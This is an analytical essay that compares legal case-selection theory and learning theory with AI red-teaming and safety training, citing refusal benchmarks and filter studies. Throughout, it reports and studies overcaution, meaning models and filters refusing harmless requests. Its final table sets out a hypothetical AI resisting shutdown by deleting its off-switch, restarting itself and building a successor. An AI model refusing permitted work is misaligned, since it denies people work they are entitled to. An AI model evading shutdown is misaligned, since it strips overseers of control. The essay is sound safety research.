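At first she uses her power to reject cases that would make a terrible rule by anyone's standards. As her power grows, she can also reject cases that would make a good rule but not the one she wants. If she can reject as many cases as she likes, she gets exactly the limit she wants.

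The effect of the litigator's power depends on how far the limit she wants is from the best one. If the gap is less than about 23.5 days, more power always improves the rule. Between 23.5 and 25 days, any amount of power is better than none, but some is better than a lot. Beyond 25 days, a powerful litigator makes the rule worse than random selection would. The middle range is so narrow that in practice the main question is whether her aims are closer to the best rule than a random case would be.

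Real examples are hard to find, partly because people disagree about which rule is best. Shahshahani suggests the 1970 case *Javins v. First National Realty*, in which a court in Washington, DC held that tenants' duty to pay rent depends on the landlord keeping their homes habitable. A legal aid office had brought the case to change the law. It chose sympathetic tenants, and its lawyers carried bags of dead mice and cockroaches into the courtroom. But other people's lawsuits continued to shape housing law, so the reformers got only part of what they wanted. Shahshahani thinks this was a good result even for people who didn't share the reformers' aims.

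### How far a red team resembles the litigator

A litigator improves a rule by holding back cases that would move it the wrong way. A red team also chooses its cases, but usually to find failures, without a particular rule in mind. A tester who finds a spectacular failure has no such reason to withhold it, even if the fix will be too broad.

Shahshahani doesn't model a tester, but the eviction example can be extended to include one. Suppose the tester brings only cases in which the 50-day limit gives the wrong result. The court then moves the limit two-thirds of the time, and the average distortion is 8.3 days, four times as much as with random cases. If the tester looks only for cases in which the limit wrongly lets the tenant stay, every move makes the limit stricter. A red team that looks only for harmful answers could affect a model in the same way.

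American law on police searches shows how a rule made from unusual cases can spread to ordinary ones without anyone planning it. Courts mostly develop that law when defendants ask them to exclude evidence of a crime, and judges don't like letting criminals go free. In cases about undercover informants, the Supreme Court held that people can't expect privacy for what they willingly tell someone else. It later applied this rule to everyone's bank records and the phone numbers they dial. Similarly, a developer may make a rule about chemistry in fiction from the requests of people pretending to be novelists, and the rule will then also apply to real novelists.

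The staff who decide which failures to fix are better placed to act as the litigator, because they can leave a failure unfixed if fixing it would do more harm. Going by the model, they could help even if their own idea of good behaviour was somewhat wrong, as long as they didn't have complete control. If one very cautious team decided everything, the AI would probably end up as cautious as that team.

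Two of Shahshahani's assumptions fit AI training well. The first is that a rule can't include every fact that matters. A novelist and a poisoner can type the same words, and the model usually can't check which of them it is talking to. After an incident, the developer may know exactly who asked and why, just as the court knows that its tenant was in hospital. But the developer can't train the model to respond to a fact it won't have. The model does read the whole conversation, though, which gives it more information than a count of days would.

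The second is the pressure to get the current case right. When a harmful answer is in the news, the developer has a strong reason to show quickly that the model no longer gives it, even if the fix also blocks some harmless requests. This is the modern version of Holmes's great case, and e is large for reasons mostly unrelated to how often the failure happens.

Other assumptions fit AI development badly. The court makes its rule from a single case and can't change it later, but a developer can wait for more reports, write its own harmless variations or retrain the model next month. It can also rerun old tests, which partly serves the same purpose as Sherwin's search for precedents because it shows where the existing behaviour was right.

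The court also moves the limit exactly as far as it needs to, while a developer can't control a fix so precisely. A close case that would change a court's rule only slightly might therefore change a model's behaviour a lot.

Finally, Shahshahani's court knows the best rule from the start and deliberately departs from it. A developer often has to work out the best rule, and much of its evidence comes from the same cases that testers and users have selected.

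## Can a rule-maker learn the right rule from cases others choose?

Judges, too, may have to learn the best rule from the cases that reach them. Economists who have modelled such courts disagree about whether judges succeed. Computer scientists who have studied a very similar problem are more hopeful, as long as the learner finds out about all its mistakes.

### How a rule affects who comes to court

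Suppose the courts make beekeepers pay for every sting in a neighbour's garden, however careful the beekeepers were. Some people in towns give up their bees, including careful keepers whose bees would hardly ever have stung anyone. The judges keep hearing cases about the beekeepers who remain, perhaps mostly commercial ones with hundreds of hives. But the judges can't learn from lawsuits how much harm the people who quit would have done, because those people no longer have bees to sting anyone.

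Hadfield's *The Quality of Law* (2006) restates an argument of this kind that she first made in 1992. Legal rules change what people do, so over time they bias the information that courts need to improve those rules. Courts learn from litigation, whereas a legislature could investigate the whole subject. Judges therefore see a biased sample even if they care only about efficiency. Rubin reads the argument as showing that judges can't move towards efficiency at all. That seems too strong, since a biased sample can still be informative. The judges in the example might learn that even commercial beekeepers cause few stings, and relax the rule.

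Barzel (2000), in *Dispute and Its Resolution*, accepts that judges see a biased sample but argues that the litigants' choices can improve the law anyway. Companies know they may end up in court over a contract, so they try to write one that a court will interpret the way they want. If many contracts share an unclear term, the first ruling on it can settle its meaning for all of them. Barzel makes this argument only for contract law. A beekeeper and a neighbour usually have no contract about stings, and a chatbot's users don't negotiate with the developer over what it will refuse.

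In a 2006 model, Hadfield sets this bias aside and studies which defendants pay to inform the judge. A defendant may know something that the court doesn't, such as a new technology that makes an old rule unsuitable, but presenting the evidence costs money. Defendants who deserve to win are more likely to pay, because the court is more likely to believe them. As evidence accumulates, judges make fewer mistakes. But the law doesn't adapt at all if evidence costs more than the amount at stake, if judges have too little reason to depart from the old rule, or if they make too many mistakes to begin with. A novelist faces the first of these obstacles when a chatbot refuses a scene, because explaining to the developer why the scene is harmless takes longer than rewording it.

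### Where a learning court ends up

*A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2010) examines what a court could learn from an unbiased supply of cases. It assumes that cases arrive at random, each with a position on a line from 0 to 1. Courts should allow conduct below some threshold θ and penalise conduct above it. The judges all want to find θ but don't know where it is.

The US Supreme Court has searched for such a point in cases about punitive damages, extra sums that punish a defendant. By Baker and Mezzetti's account, it accepted awards of 4 times the ordinary compensation in 1991 and 10 times in 1993, and rejected awards of 500 times in 1996 and 145 times in 2003. If there is a single limit, these rulings put it between 10 and 145 times ordinary compensation.

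In the model, the court always knows the highest point it has found acceptable and the lowest it has found unacceptable, and θ lies in the gap between them. When a case falls in the gap, the court can investigate it fully, which takes effort C and reveals the right answer. It can instead decide by analogy with the nearer precedent, which takes no effort but risks an error that causes a loss L.

Investigating a case right next to a precedent is never worthwhile, because the precedent is almost certainly a good guide. Guessing is riskiest in the middle of the gap, where the court would be wrong half the time and lose L/2 on average. If an investigation costs no more than L/2, the court keeps investigating, the gap keeps shrinking and the law converges on θ. If it costs more, the court may still investigate for a while because the answers help with later cases. It stops once the gap is no wider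 than:

ΔS = 4(1 − δ)(2C − L) / (δL)

Here δ is the value the court places on the next period relative to the present one. Suppose δ is 0.9 and an error costs $10,000. If an investigation costs up to $5,000, the court eventually learns the right rule. At $6,000, it stops investigating when the gap is about 9% of the line, and at $8,000, when it is about 27%. At $16,250 or more, it never investigates. The court then sets its limit in the middle of the gap and leaves it there, knowing that it will decide some cases wrongly.

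A court that learns in this way may treat identical cases differently. In one of Baker and Mezzetti's examples, children trespass on a sand pit and hurt themselves. The court has already held an owner with a poor fence liable to preschool children (0.8 on the line), and an owner with a tall fence and warning signs not liable to drunken teenagers (0.2). It investigates only cases between 0.4 and 0.6. When ten-year-olds climb a fairly good fence, at 0.62, it holds the owner liable by analogy with the preschoolers. It then investigates a case involving eleven-year-olds, at 0.58, and finds for the owner. The gap between precedents now runs from 0.58 to 0.8, so the next case at 0.62 is close to the new precedent, and the owner wins.

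For an AI developer, an error matters more when people make the request often. A developer could reasonably spend weeks investigating a wrongful refusal that the model repeats a million times, but perhaps not even an hour on one that affects three novelists a year.

*Endogenous cases and the evolution of the common law* (Parameswaran, 2018) extends Baker and Mezzetti's model by letting people react to the law. Suppose courts have ruled that a brewery may run its noisy machines for 40 hours a week and that 60 hours is too many. A brewery that wants to run them for 50 hours might have to compensate its neighbours, so it may stay at 40. If every brewery does the same, no court will hear a case about 50 hours. In Parameswaran's model, the law settles because people no longer have reason to do anything legally controversial. Some doubt about the law remains, and the settled rule may be inefficient.

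A broad ruling, which covers more than the case at hand, can reduce doubt about what the law allows, but it may make a mistake permanent. A narrow ruling avoids that risk but may deter people from useful acts whose legality is unclear. Parameswaran quotes Supreme Court justices on each side. In 2010 Anthony Kennedy warned that a broad ruling might affect future cases in ways nobody could predict. In 2004 Stephen Breyer objected to proceeding piecemeal when tens of thousands of criminal cases might need new sentences or even new trials.

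*Learning the Law Together* (Cameron and Kornhauser, 2023) is more optimistic: in its model, the order of the cases affects the law along the way, but the law still converges on the best rule. Convergence is faster when people adapt to the law, because more of the cases then provide new information. The difference from Parameswaran's result may depend on how much people change their behaviour when the law changes. The court learns something new if a brewery that ran its machines for 70 hours cuts back to 55 and the neighbours sue, but nothing if the brewery cuts back to 40.

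| Model | Main assumption | Where the law ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield (1992) | The rule in force changes what people do, and therefore which cases arise | Judges may never get the evidence they need, even if they want efficient rules |
| Baker and Mezzetti | Cases arrive at random, and investigating them is costly | At the efficient rule if an investigation costs at most half as much as an error; otherwise partly wrong |
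| Parameswaran | People stop making legally controversial choices as the law develops | Settled, with some doubt left and possibly an inefficient rule |
| Cameron and Kornhauser | Each case reveals part of the best rule, and learning from it is free | At the best rule, by a path that depends on the order of cases; partly wrong if learning is costly |

Some litigants also have reasons to keep the law unclear. In *The Evolution of the Common Law with Strategic Litigants*, Parameswaran and Samuel (2025) study a setting where clearer law usually helps defendants, so plaintiffs may settle or drop a claim even if going to court would cost them nothing. A regulator thinking about the long run may therefore leave a question open, while a company thinking similarly far ahead may provoke a test case to resolve it.

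### At most ten mistakes

Learning theory is the study of what programs can learn from examples. Much of it assumes that the examples are a random sample from some fixed source. The branch called online learning does not, as Kakade explains in the lecture notes *Mistake Bound Model, Halving Algorithm, Linear Classifiers, & Perceptron*. Its results therefore hold even if an adversary picks the examples.

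*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) describes a simple method called the halving algorithm. Suppose there are 1,024 candidate rules for what a model should refuse, and one of them is right. For each new request, the learner follows the majority of the remaining candidates. It then receives the right answer and crosses out every candidate that was wrong. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, the majority was wrong, so it crosses out at least half of the remaining candidates. Ten mistakes are enough to reduce the 1,024 candidates to the right one, so there can't be an eleventh.

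With N candidates, the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, which is fewer than 20 for a million candidates and fewer than 30 for a billion. This limit holds no matter who picks the requests or in what order. It also holds if the learner updates its list only after mistakes, which is roughly how the find-and-fix cycle works. By this measure, a biased supply of cases does no lasting harm.

Littlestone's own algorithm addresses the worry that a model will learn from the wrong feature of a case, such as the fictional frame of the chemist prompt. It can learn rules such as "refuse if the request has any of these few features". Its maximum number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features, so going from a thousand irrelevant features to a million would roughly double it. Experiments suggested that the mistakes of an older method, the perceptron, grow in proportion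 to the number of irrelevant features, so the same change would multiply them by a thousand. Two learners shown the same cases can therefore need very different numbers of corrections.

The ten-mistake limit depends on conditions that AI training often fails to meet:

- The right rule has to be among the candidates. If a novelist and a poisoner type the same words, no rule based on the words alone is right for both of them.
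- Every correction has to be right. If a reviewer labels one harmless request as harmful, the learner crosses out the right rule and never gets it back.
- Mistakes count only on the requests that somebody presents. If testers ask only about chemistry, candidates that disagree about medical advice can all stay on the list.

The limit also allows the mistakes to happen at any time. Littlestone points out that someone could repeat one example any number of times before presenting unfamiliar ones. A model that has gone a year without a new failure may have learned the right rule, or its testers may have kept trying the same cases.

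A learner that makes few mistakes in training can also do well afterwards, but the standard guarantees assume that later requests come from the same source as the training examples. A developer who trains a model on attackers' prompts and then releases it to novelists can't rely on those guarantees. A language model also doesn't keep a list of candidate rules, so when a new fix makes it forget an old fix, it could again follow rules that it had already ruled out.

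### Correcting the learner's own mistakes

In 1987, the computer scientist Dana Angluin studied a form of learning even closer to the find-and-fix cycle. The learner proposes a complete rule, and a teacher either confirms it or supplies a counterexample, which can be any case the rule gets wrong. If the learner always proposes a rule that answers each case as most of the remaining candidate rules do, each counterexample eliminates at least half of them. With 1,024 candidates, the learner needs at most ten counterexamples to find a rule that is right about every case, including those the teacher never presented.

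This guarantee covers every possible case because the teacher always finds a counterexample if there is one. A red team would have to be equally thorough and look for wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers. Real testers run out of time, so a developer can't treat their failure to find a counterexample as confirmation that the AI has learned the right rule.

Some cases come up only because of what the learner has done. Suppose a program learns to drive by copying recordings of a good driver. Good drivers rarely drift towards the edge of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back. If the program has a 1% chance of going off course at each of 100 steps and never recovers, it spends an average of 37 steps off course. If it always recovered by the next step, it would spend only about one step off course.

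In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell proposed a solution called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The program drives, and an expert says what it should have done in the situations it got into. DAgger adds these answers to all the earlier examples, retrains the program and repeats the process. A chatbot can similarly get into trouble during a long role-play, when its own earlier replies lead to a situation that no training example covered. Red teams help find such situations by attacking each new version. But DAgger's expert also reviews situations that the program handled well, while a developer mostly sees situations that somebody reported.

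### When people report only harmful answers

The ten-mistake limit assumes that the learner is told about every mistake it makes on the cases presented. This assumption would fail in the extreme case where people reported harmful answers but never wrongful refusals.

Suppose chemistry requests are scored from 0, for a completely harmless question, to 100, for a request for a poison gas recipe. The model should answer everything below 60 and refuse the rest, but the developer doesn't know this. The developer sets a limit, and the model answers only requests below it. If the limit is 80, the model gives harmful answers to requests between 60 and 80, and sooner or later somebody reports one. If the limit is 60, there are no harmful answers to report, but the same is true if it is 40, or if it is 0 and the model refuses everything. From the reports alone, the developer can't tell whether the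 limit is right or too low.

How far the limit falls depends on how precise the fixes are. If a report about a request at 70 moved the limit to exactly 70, and the next report moved it to 63, the limit would approach 60 without ever passing it. Developers can't make fixes that precise. If each fix moves the limit 10 points too far, a report about a request at 65 moves it to 55, and the reports stop. The model now refuses harmless requests between 55 and 60, and nobody reports those refusals to the developer.

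Correct reports can't push the limit any lower, because they stop once the model gives no more harmful answers. Mistaken reports can still lower it. Somebody may think a harmless answer at 50 is dangerous, and if the developer agrees, the limit drops to 40. Nothing moves it back up, so enough of these mistakes will produce a model that refuses everything. The steady-state formula gives the same result. If nobody challenges wrongful refusals and the developer sometimes spoils good answers, the long-run share of harmless requests that the model answers is zero.

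Reports from both sides prevent this. Suppose the developer starts with a limit of 50 and, after each report, moves it to the midpoint of the range that could still contain the right limit.

| Report | Where the right limit could still be | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 to 100 | 50 |
| Wrongful refusal at 55 | 55 to 100 | 77.5 |
| Harmful answer at 70 | 55 to 70 | 62.5 |
| Harmful answer at 61 | 55 to 61 | 58 |
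| Wrongful refusal at 59 | 59 to 61 | 60 |

Four reports narrow the range from 100 points to 2, much as the Supreme Court's rulings narrowed the range for punitive damages from both ends. This is the halving algorithm applied to a line. The developer always sets the limit in the middle of the remaining range, so a mistake on either side eliminates at least half of it. A developer who heard only about harmful answers would never have moved the limit from 50, because a model with that limit gives no harmful answers.

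Reports of wrongful refusals can be rare, since a single one at 55 was enough to start moving the limit. If people report only one refusal in a thousand, the developer learns slowly but can still find the right limit, provided the reports are accurate and the developer acts on them.

Computer scientists call learning from one-sided reports "apple tasting", because a taster finds out whether an apple is rotten only by biting into it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter, whose users see the messages it lets through but often don't check the ones it blocks. For a chatbot, answering a request is like tasting the apple, and refusing is like throwing it away.

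How hard it is to learn the right rule depends on which rules are possible. Suppose there are endless kinds of request and only one is harmful. A model that answers everything until it is told of a mistake will make only one. If instead only one kind is harmless, a model that heard about every mistake would also make just one. But if it hears about harmful answers and not about needless refusals, it can find the harmless kind only by answering requests that are almost certainly harmful. Raman and colleagues show that the number of mistakes then grows with the square root of the number of requests, so 100 times as many requests lead to roughly 10 times as many mistakes.

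If the list of candidate rules is finite, the learner can keep its mistakes below a fixed number however long the process lasts. It can do this by answering a request whenever any remaining candidate would allow it. It then never refuses wrongly, and each harmful answer eliminates at least one candidate. But with 1,024 candidates, it could give 1,023 harmful answers, whereas a learner told about every mistake, including wrong refusals, would make at most ten. A developer might accept that many harmful answers if they were rude jokes, but not if they helped someone make poison gas.

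Baker and Mezzetti conjecture something similar for courts. If one side can bring cases more easily, they expect that a court trying to learn will lean against that side when it relies on precedent. This makes sense if that side will return to court whenever the court errs against it. Since people report harmful answers more readily than refusals, the equivalent for a developer would be to let the model answer when in doubt.

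A developer can also choose which cases to look at first. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) study a learner that picks the order of its cases but still gets feedback only on the ones it accepts. For some sets of rules, the number of mistakes grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases, a rate that never occurs when an opponent picks the cases. For others, it still grows roughly with the square root or even in direct proportion, so controlling the order can't always make up for one-sided feedback.

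A developer would soon notice if its model refused everything, because its customers would leave. It is much less likely to notice narrower mistakes. The right limit differs by subject, so a report about chemistry may be little help in setting the limit for medical advice. In the earlier example of a million conversations, users reported ten of the 10,000 wrongful refusals. If those refusals covered 100 subjects, at least 90 subjects would have no reports, and the developer would have to test the model directly to discover any mistakes there.

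## Does training on found failures make models too cautious?

If people report only harmful answers and each fix goes slightly too far, a model can end up refusing harmless requests with nothing to correct it. In the most direct experiment on this, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained two small language models on prompts the models had failed on, then measured how often the models refused harmless requests (*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*).

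### Training on the worst failures

The larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Gupta and colleagues took 5,000 hostile prompts from a public collection called WildJailbreak and had the model answer each one 64 times. Three other programs judged every answer, which counted as harmful if at least two of them judged it harmful. A prompt's harmful rate was the share of its answers that were harmful, so 16 harmful answers out of 64 gave a rate of 25%.

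The model never answered 2,607 of the prompts harmfully, so it had nothing to learn from them. It always answered another five harmfully, which left no harmless reply to train on. The researchers ranked the remaining 2,388 prompts from hardest to easiest by how often the model answered them harmfully. They used one of the model's own harmless replies as the target answer for each prompt.

They then trained separate copies of the model in five ways:

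- **Hard:** the hardest half of the ranked prompts, which had drawn harmful answers at least 9% of the time.
- **Random:** a random half of the same ranked prompts.
- **Control:** the same number of plain harmless prompts, with the model's own answers as targets.
- **Hard-Mixed:** the Hard prompts, alternating with an equal number of harmless look-alikes. These read like attacks, often with a role-play or a hypothetical, but ask for something innocent, and their target answers were helpful.
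- **Random-Mixed:** the Random prompts, alternating with the same look-alikes.

The table shows how each copy did on held-out tests. The ranges for look-alikes cover two test sets.

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Look-alikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 20–22% | 4.5% |
| Control | 12.8% | 28–32% | 4.7% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 80–84% | 32.0% |
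| Random | 3.1% | 74–79% | 35.7% |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 49–51% | 14.3% |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 30–40% | 16.7% |

Hard training stopped most of the attacks, but the model then refused at least four in five look-alikes and nearly a third of plain harmless prompts. The Control copy refused plain prompts hardly more often than the original, so extra training alone doesn't explain the refusals.

Random failures did about as much damage as the hardest ones, so picking the hardest failures wasn't the main problem either. Every prompt in both the Hard and Random sets was an attack, so neither set gave the model any reason to help with a request that looked like one. This is what we would expect from the eviction example when a tester brings only cases in which the limit is too lenient.

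Suppose a chatbot gets a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks and the rest resemble those in the plain harmless test. Hard training would prevent 94 harmful answers and cause about 275,000 extra refusals, or nearly 3,000 for each harmful answer prevented. A developer would notice this increase in refusals before release, but might miss a similar one confined to one subject.

### What the look-alikes repaired

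Adding the look-alikes undid between half and two-thirds of the extra refusals that Hard training had caused, but it also undid about a third of the reduction in attacks. This is clearly a better tradeoff for a developer who cares about both, though the model still refused look-alikes more than twice as often as it had originally.

The choice between hard and random failures mattered more once the training data included the look-alikes. Hard-Mixed let fewer attacks through than Random-Mixed (5.1% against 7.9%) but refused more look-alikes (49–51% against 30–40%). The smaller, 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues suggest that very hard prompts push a model towards refusing anything that resembles an attack, while a broader selection teaches it to make finer distinctions. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

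The safety gains from mixed training were also less robust than the table suggests. On a second set of attacks, Hard-Mixed training lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's failure rate only slightly, from 3.2% to 2.9%, and Random-Mixed training raised it to 4.4%.

These numbers may not apply to current commercial models. Both Llama models are small and date from 2024. The researchers tested only one training method, which adjusts a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged, and only one ratio of attacks to look-alikes. They also chose to report results at the halfway point after looking at how difficult the prompts were. The smaller model became more over-cautious than the larger one, refusing 90–94% of look-alikes after Hard training and still refusing 66–72% after Hard-Mixed training. More capable models may therefore be better at telling look-alikes from attacks, but two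 models are too few to establish a trend.

### Rewarding a safe answer

Over-caution may also come from treating refusal as the correct answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from this with GPT-5. The paper gives two prompts that ask for the same technical details about setting off a small pyrotechnic charge remotely. The earlier model o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse dangerous requests, fully answered the prompt that sounded like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which sounded only slightly more suspicious. Refusal training had made o3 sensitive to the wording of a request, even though the danger depended on the content of the answer.

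The replacement, called safe completion, scores the answer. One program rates its safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another rates its helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

r = h · s

For the novelist who wants a scene about an old chemist, a scene with a working recipe might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A flat refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.1. A good scene without the recipe could get 0.9 or more. Training therefore favours answers that are both safe and useful. If no such answer exists, the model can still get some reward by explaining its refusal and suggesting alternatives.

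To test this, OpenAI trained two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training. People compared the two models' answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. The safe-completion model's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful.

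This is good evidence that developers don't have to rely on bare refusals to make models safe, but weaker evidence that harmless users get more of what they ask for. In OpenAI's automatic grading, the big gain in helpfulness was on malicious prompts, where a bare refusal scored 1 out of 4 and a reply with some safety information scored 2. The gains on harmless prompts were small. GPT-5 also withheld the pyrotechnic figures that o3 had given, so a licensed fireworks technician would get less from the newer model.

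### Filters that refuse less

Anthropic's filters, called constitutional classifiers, show more clearly how caution fell over time. The filters learn from examples based on written rules, which allow recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version cut the success rate of a set of machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points.

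The next generation brought that down to 0.05%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It also seems harder to break. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. At the old rate, they would have found about four, so some of the difference could be luck.

The comparison of refusals is rough too. The 0.38-point difference was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 conversations, and it wasn't statistically significant. The 0.05%, from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), is the share of real traffic that the new filter flagged while running in the background. If some of the flagged exchanges were real attacks, the filter's rate of wrongful refusals was below 0.05%.

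Two features of the design help explain how both kinds of error could fall at once. First, the older system evaluated the request and the reply separately, while the new one evaluates the reply together with the request, so it can detect that "food flavourings" is a code for something else. Second, an initial check that uses little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate check instead of refusing them. The new filter improves much as the law does in the dog-bite model, by taking another relevant fact into account.

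Cunningham and colleagues also fixed the refusal rate before they measured safety. When they tested successive designs, they set each filter to flag 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations, then had people attack it. This meant a filter couldn't look safer just because it refused more.

### A jump in caution, then complaints

Caution rose sharply again in June 2026, when Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5. Its filters covered biology and cybersecurity, and handed suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to early Anthropic data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

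Outside testers triggered the filters much more often because they asked harder questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic expected the biggest change on everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was being more conservative at first and would improve.

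This looks like the two-sided reporting that an AI company needs to find the right limit. The people who complained were mostly developers who pay for access, use the model every day and can move to a competitor. One of them, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. These customers are what Rubin calls repeat players, and most novelists aren't, so complaints may correct over-caution in programming long before they do in fiction.

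### Has caution fallen while safety rose?

Researchers began building tests for over-refusal in 2023. XSTest, one of the earliest, contains 250 harmless prompts that look unsafe, like asking how to "kill" a frozen computer program. Newer tests use harder prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) ran several of these tests on six commercial models in August 2026. The table compares XSTest with FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts, and HarmBench, a set of harmful ones.

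| Model | XSTest refused | FalseReject refused | HarmBench refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 15.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 45.2% | 98.4% |

The figures for Opus 5 include prompts that Anthropic's filter blocked. The other companies' filters blocked few, and the table leaves those out.

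XSTest is now so easy for these models that it can't distinguish between them. That is progress, although the prompts have been public for three years and developers may have trained on them. The FalseReject figures are much higher, but they are a poor guide to ordinary use because FalseReject's prompts are unusually likely to draw a refusal.

Models that refuse more of the harmful prompts mostly refuse more of the harmless ones too. But the trade-off isn't fixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about 20 percentage points more harmful prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol and almost the same share of harmless ones. (A low HarmBench figure doesn't necessarily mean that a model gave dangerous answers, because a safe partial answer doesn't count as a refusal.)

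The differences are even larger in biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave many models the same prompts, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.6% to 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. Models from different companies should be much closer together if repairing failures inevitably led to one level of caution. Their developers have evidently chosen different limits or measured different things.

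Companies' own tests usually show very little over-refusal. In its July 2026 system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model declined all 300 prohibited requests about elections and wrongly refused at most 0.17% of 300 harmless ones. Refusals of harmless questions about diet and fitness were even rarer. However, in a cybersecurity test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Sonnet 5 refused more malicious requests than Opus 5 (92.4% compared with 89.0%) but completed fewer of the permitted ones (91.6% compared with 99.8%).

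These tests can miss over-caution that comes from a filter. Anthropic ran the Claude Code test without the extra safeguards that may apply in real use. Its June system card describes very low over-refusal by Fable 5 itself on several kinds of prompt, but that same month the model's filters were frustrating biologists and programmers. Jordan found that the filter, not the model, caused half of Opus 5's refusals across all the tests, and 74% of them on one set of difficult harmless prompts.

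The results also depend on who decides that a request is harmless. Anthropic lists it as an improvement that Opus 5 declined to write tweets reacting to a debate in the voices of several fictional people, because someone could use them as templates for a fake grassroots campaign. A satirist or a teacher might call that an over-refusal. If the developer labels such requests as harmful, refusing them doesn't raise the model's measured over-refusal rate.

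Even so, XSTest, the successive filters and the comparison of GPT-5 with o3 are all evidence against a permanent drift towards caution. Developers have reduced needless refusals without an obvious loss of safety, and sometimes safety has improved. They did this mainly where they measured those refusals or where paying customers complained. In biology and cybersecurity, caution can still rise suddenly when a company thinks a new model is more dangerous, and it may take months to fall.

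### From a narrow rule to a broad habit

Training a model to follow a rule can also change how it handles requests the rule wasn't meant for. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, gives the example of a rule to always recommend professional help on emotional subjects, even when this doesn't serve the person. Anthropic argues that a model trained on such a rule might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping people. It could then do the same in conversations that have nothing to do with emotions.

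The hardness experiment supports a weaker version of this worry. Gupta and colleagues trained the Hard copy only on attacks, and it became seven times as likely to refuse plain harmless prompts, while the Control copy barely changed. But refusing too much is different from being self-protective. To test Anthropic's argument, researchers would have to train a model on the rule about professional help and then look for evasive answers on topics such as tax or car repair.

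Anthropic's bias tests of Opus 5 give a possible example of a habit applied too widely. When a passage lacked the information to answer a question about two people, the model always said so, but it was right only 81.6% of the time when the passage contained the answer. In one example, a family on welfare skipped a parent–teacher conference and a well-off family attended. Asked who neglected their children's education, the model replied that nobody could tell. A model that has learned not to guess from stereotypes may also hesitate when it doesn't need to guess, although these scores can't show which training caused the mistake.

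Removing dangerous material from the training data can similarly make models worse at answering harmless questions. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, trained small models on facts about invented drugs, leaving out every text that explained how to cause a harmful effect. Attackers could still get such explanations about 31% of the time, because the models inferred them from ordinary descriptions of side effects. Removing those descriptions too made attacks almost useless, but it also cut the models' accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%.

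Current commercial models seem less cautious about whole subjects than these results might suggest. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused to provide something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote each request to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The model then answered every time in 263 of the cases, compared with about 29 expected by chance. All the original requests were borderline ones that the model sometimes answered, so rewording may work less well for topics that a model always refuses to discuss.

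## Do fixes carry over to failures nobody has found yet?

Testers find only a tiny share of the hostile prompts that people could write. Training a model on those prompts is much more useful if it also prevents harmful answers that nobody has found yet. Some writers on AI safety expect that it won't prevent them in a sufficiently capable system, because after each fix the harmful behaviour will just reappear in other cases.

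### Blocking one option at a time

Arbital's *Patch resistance*, an article on a website about AI alignment, calls a problem patch-resistant if most simple fixes would make it reappear somewhere else. In its main example, programmers want to be able to shut down an AI that can rewrite its own code.

| The programmers' fix | The AI's next move |
|---|---|
| Write a shutdown function into its code | It deletes the function, because it can't achieve its goal while it is off |
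| Deduct a million points if it deletes or blocks the function | It adds a function that restarts it after each shutdown |
| Deduct a million points if it keeps running after a shutdown | It builds a second AI to continue the work |

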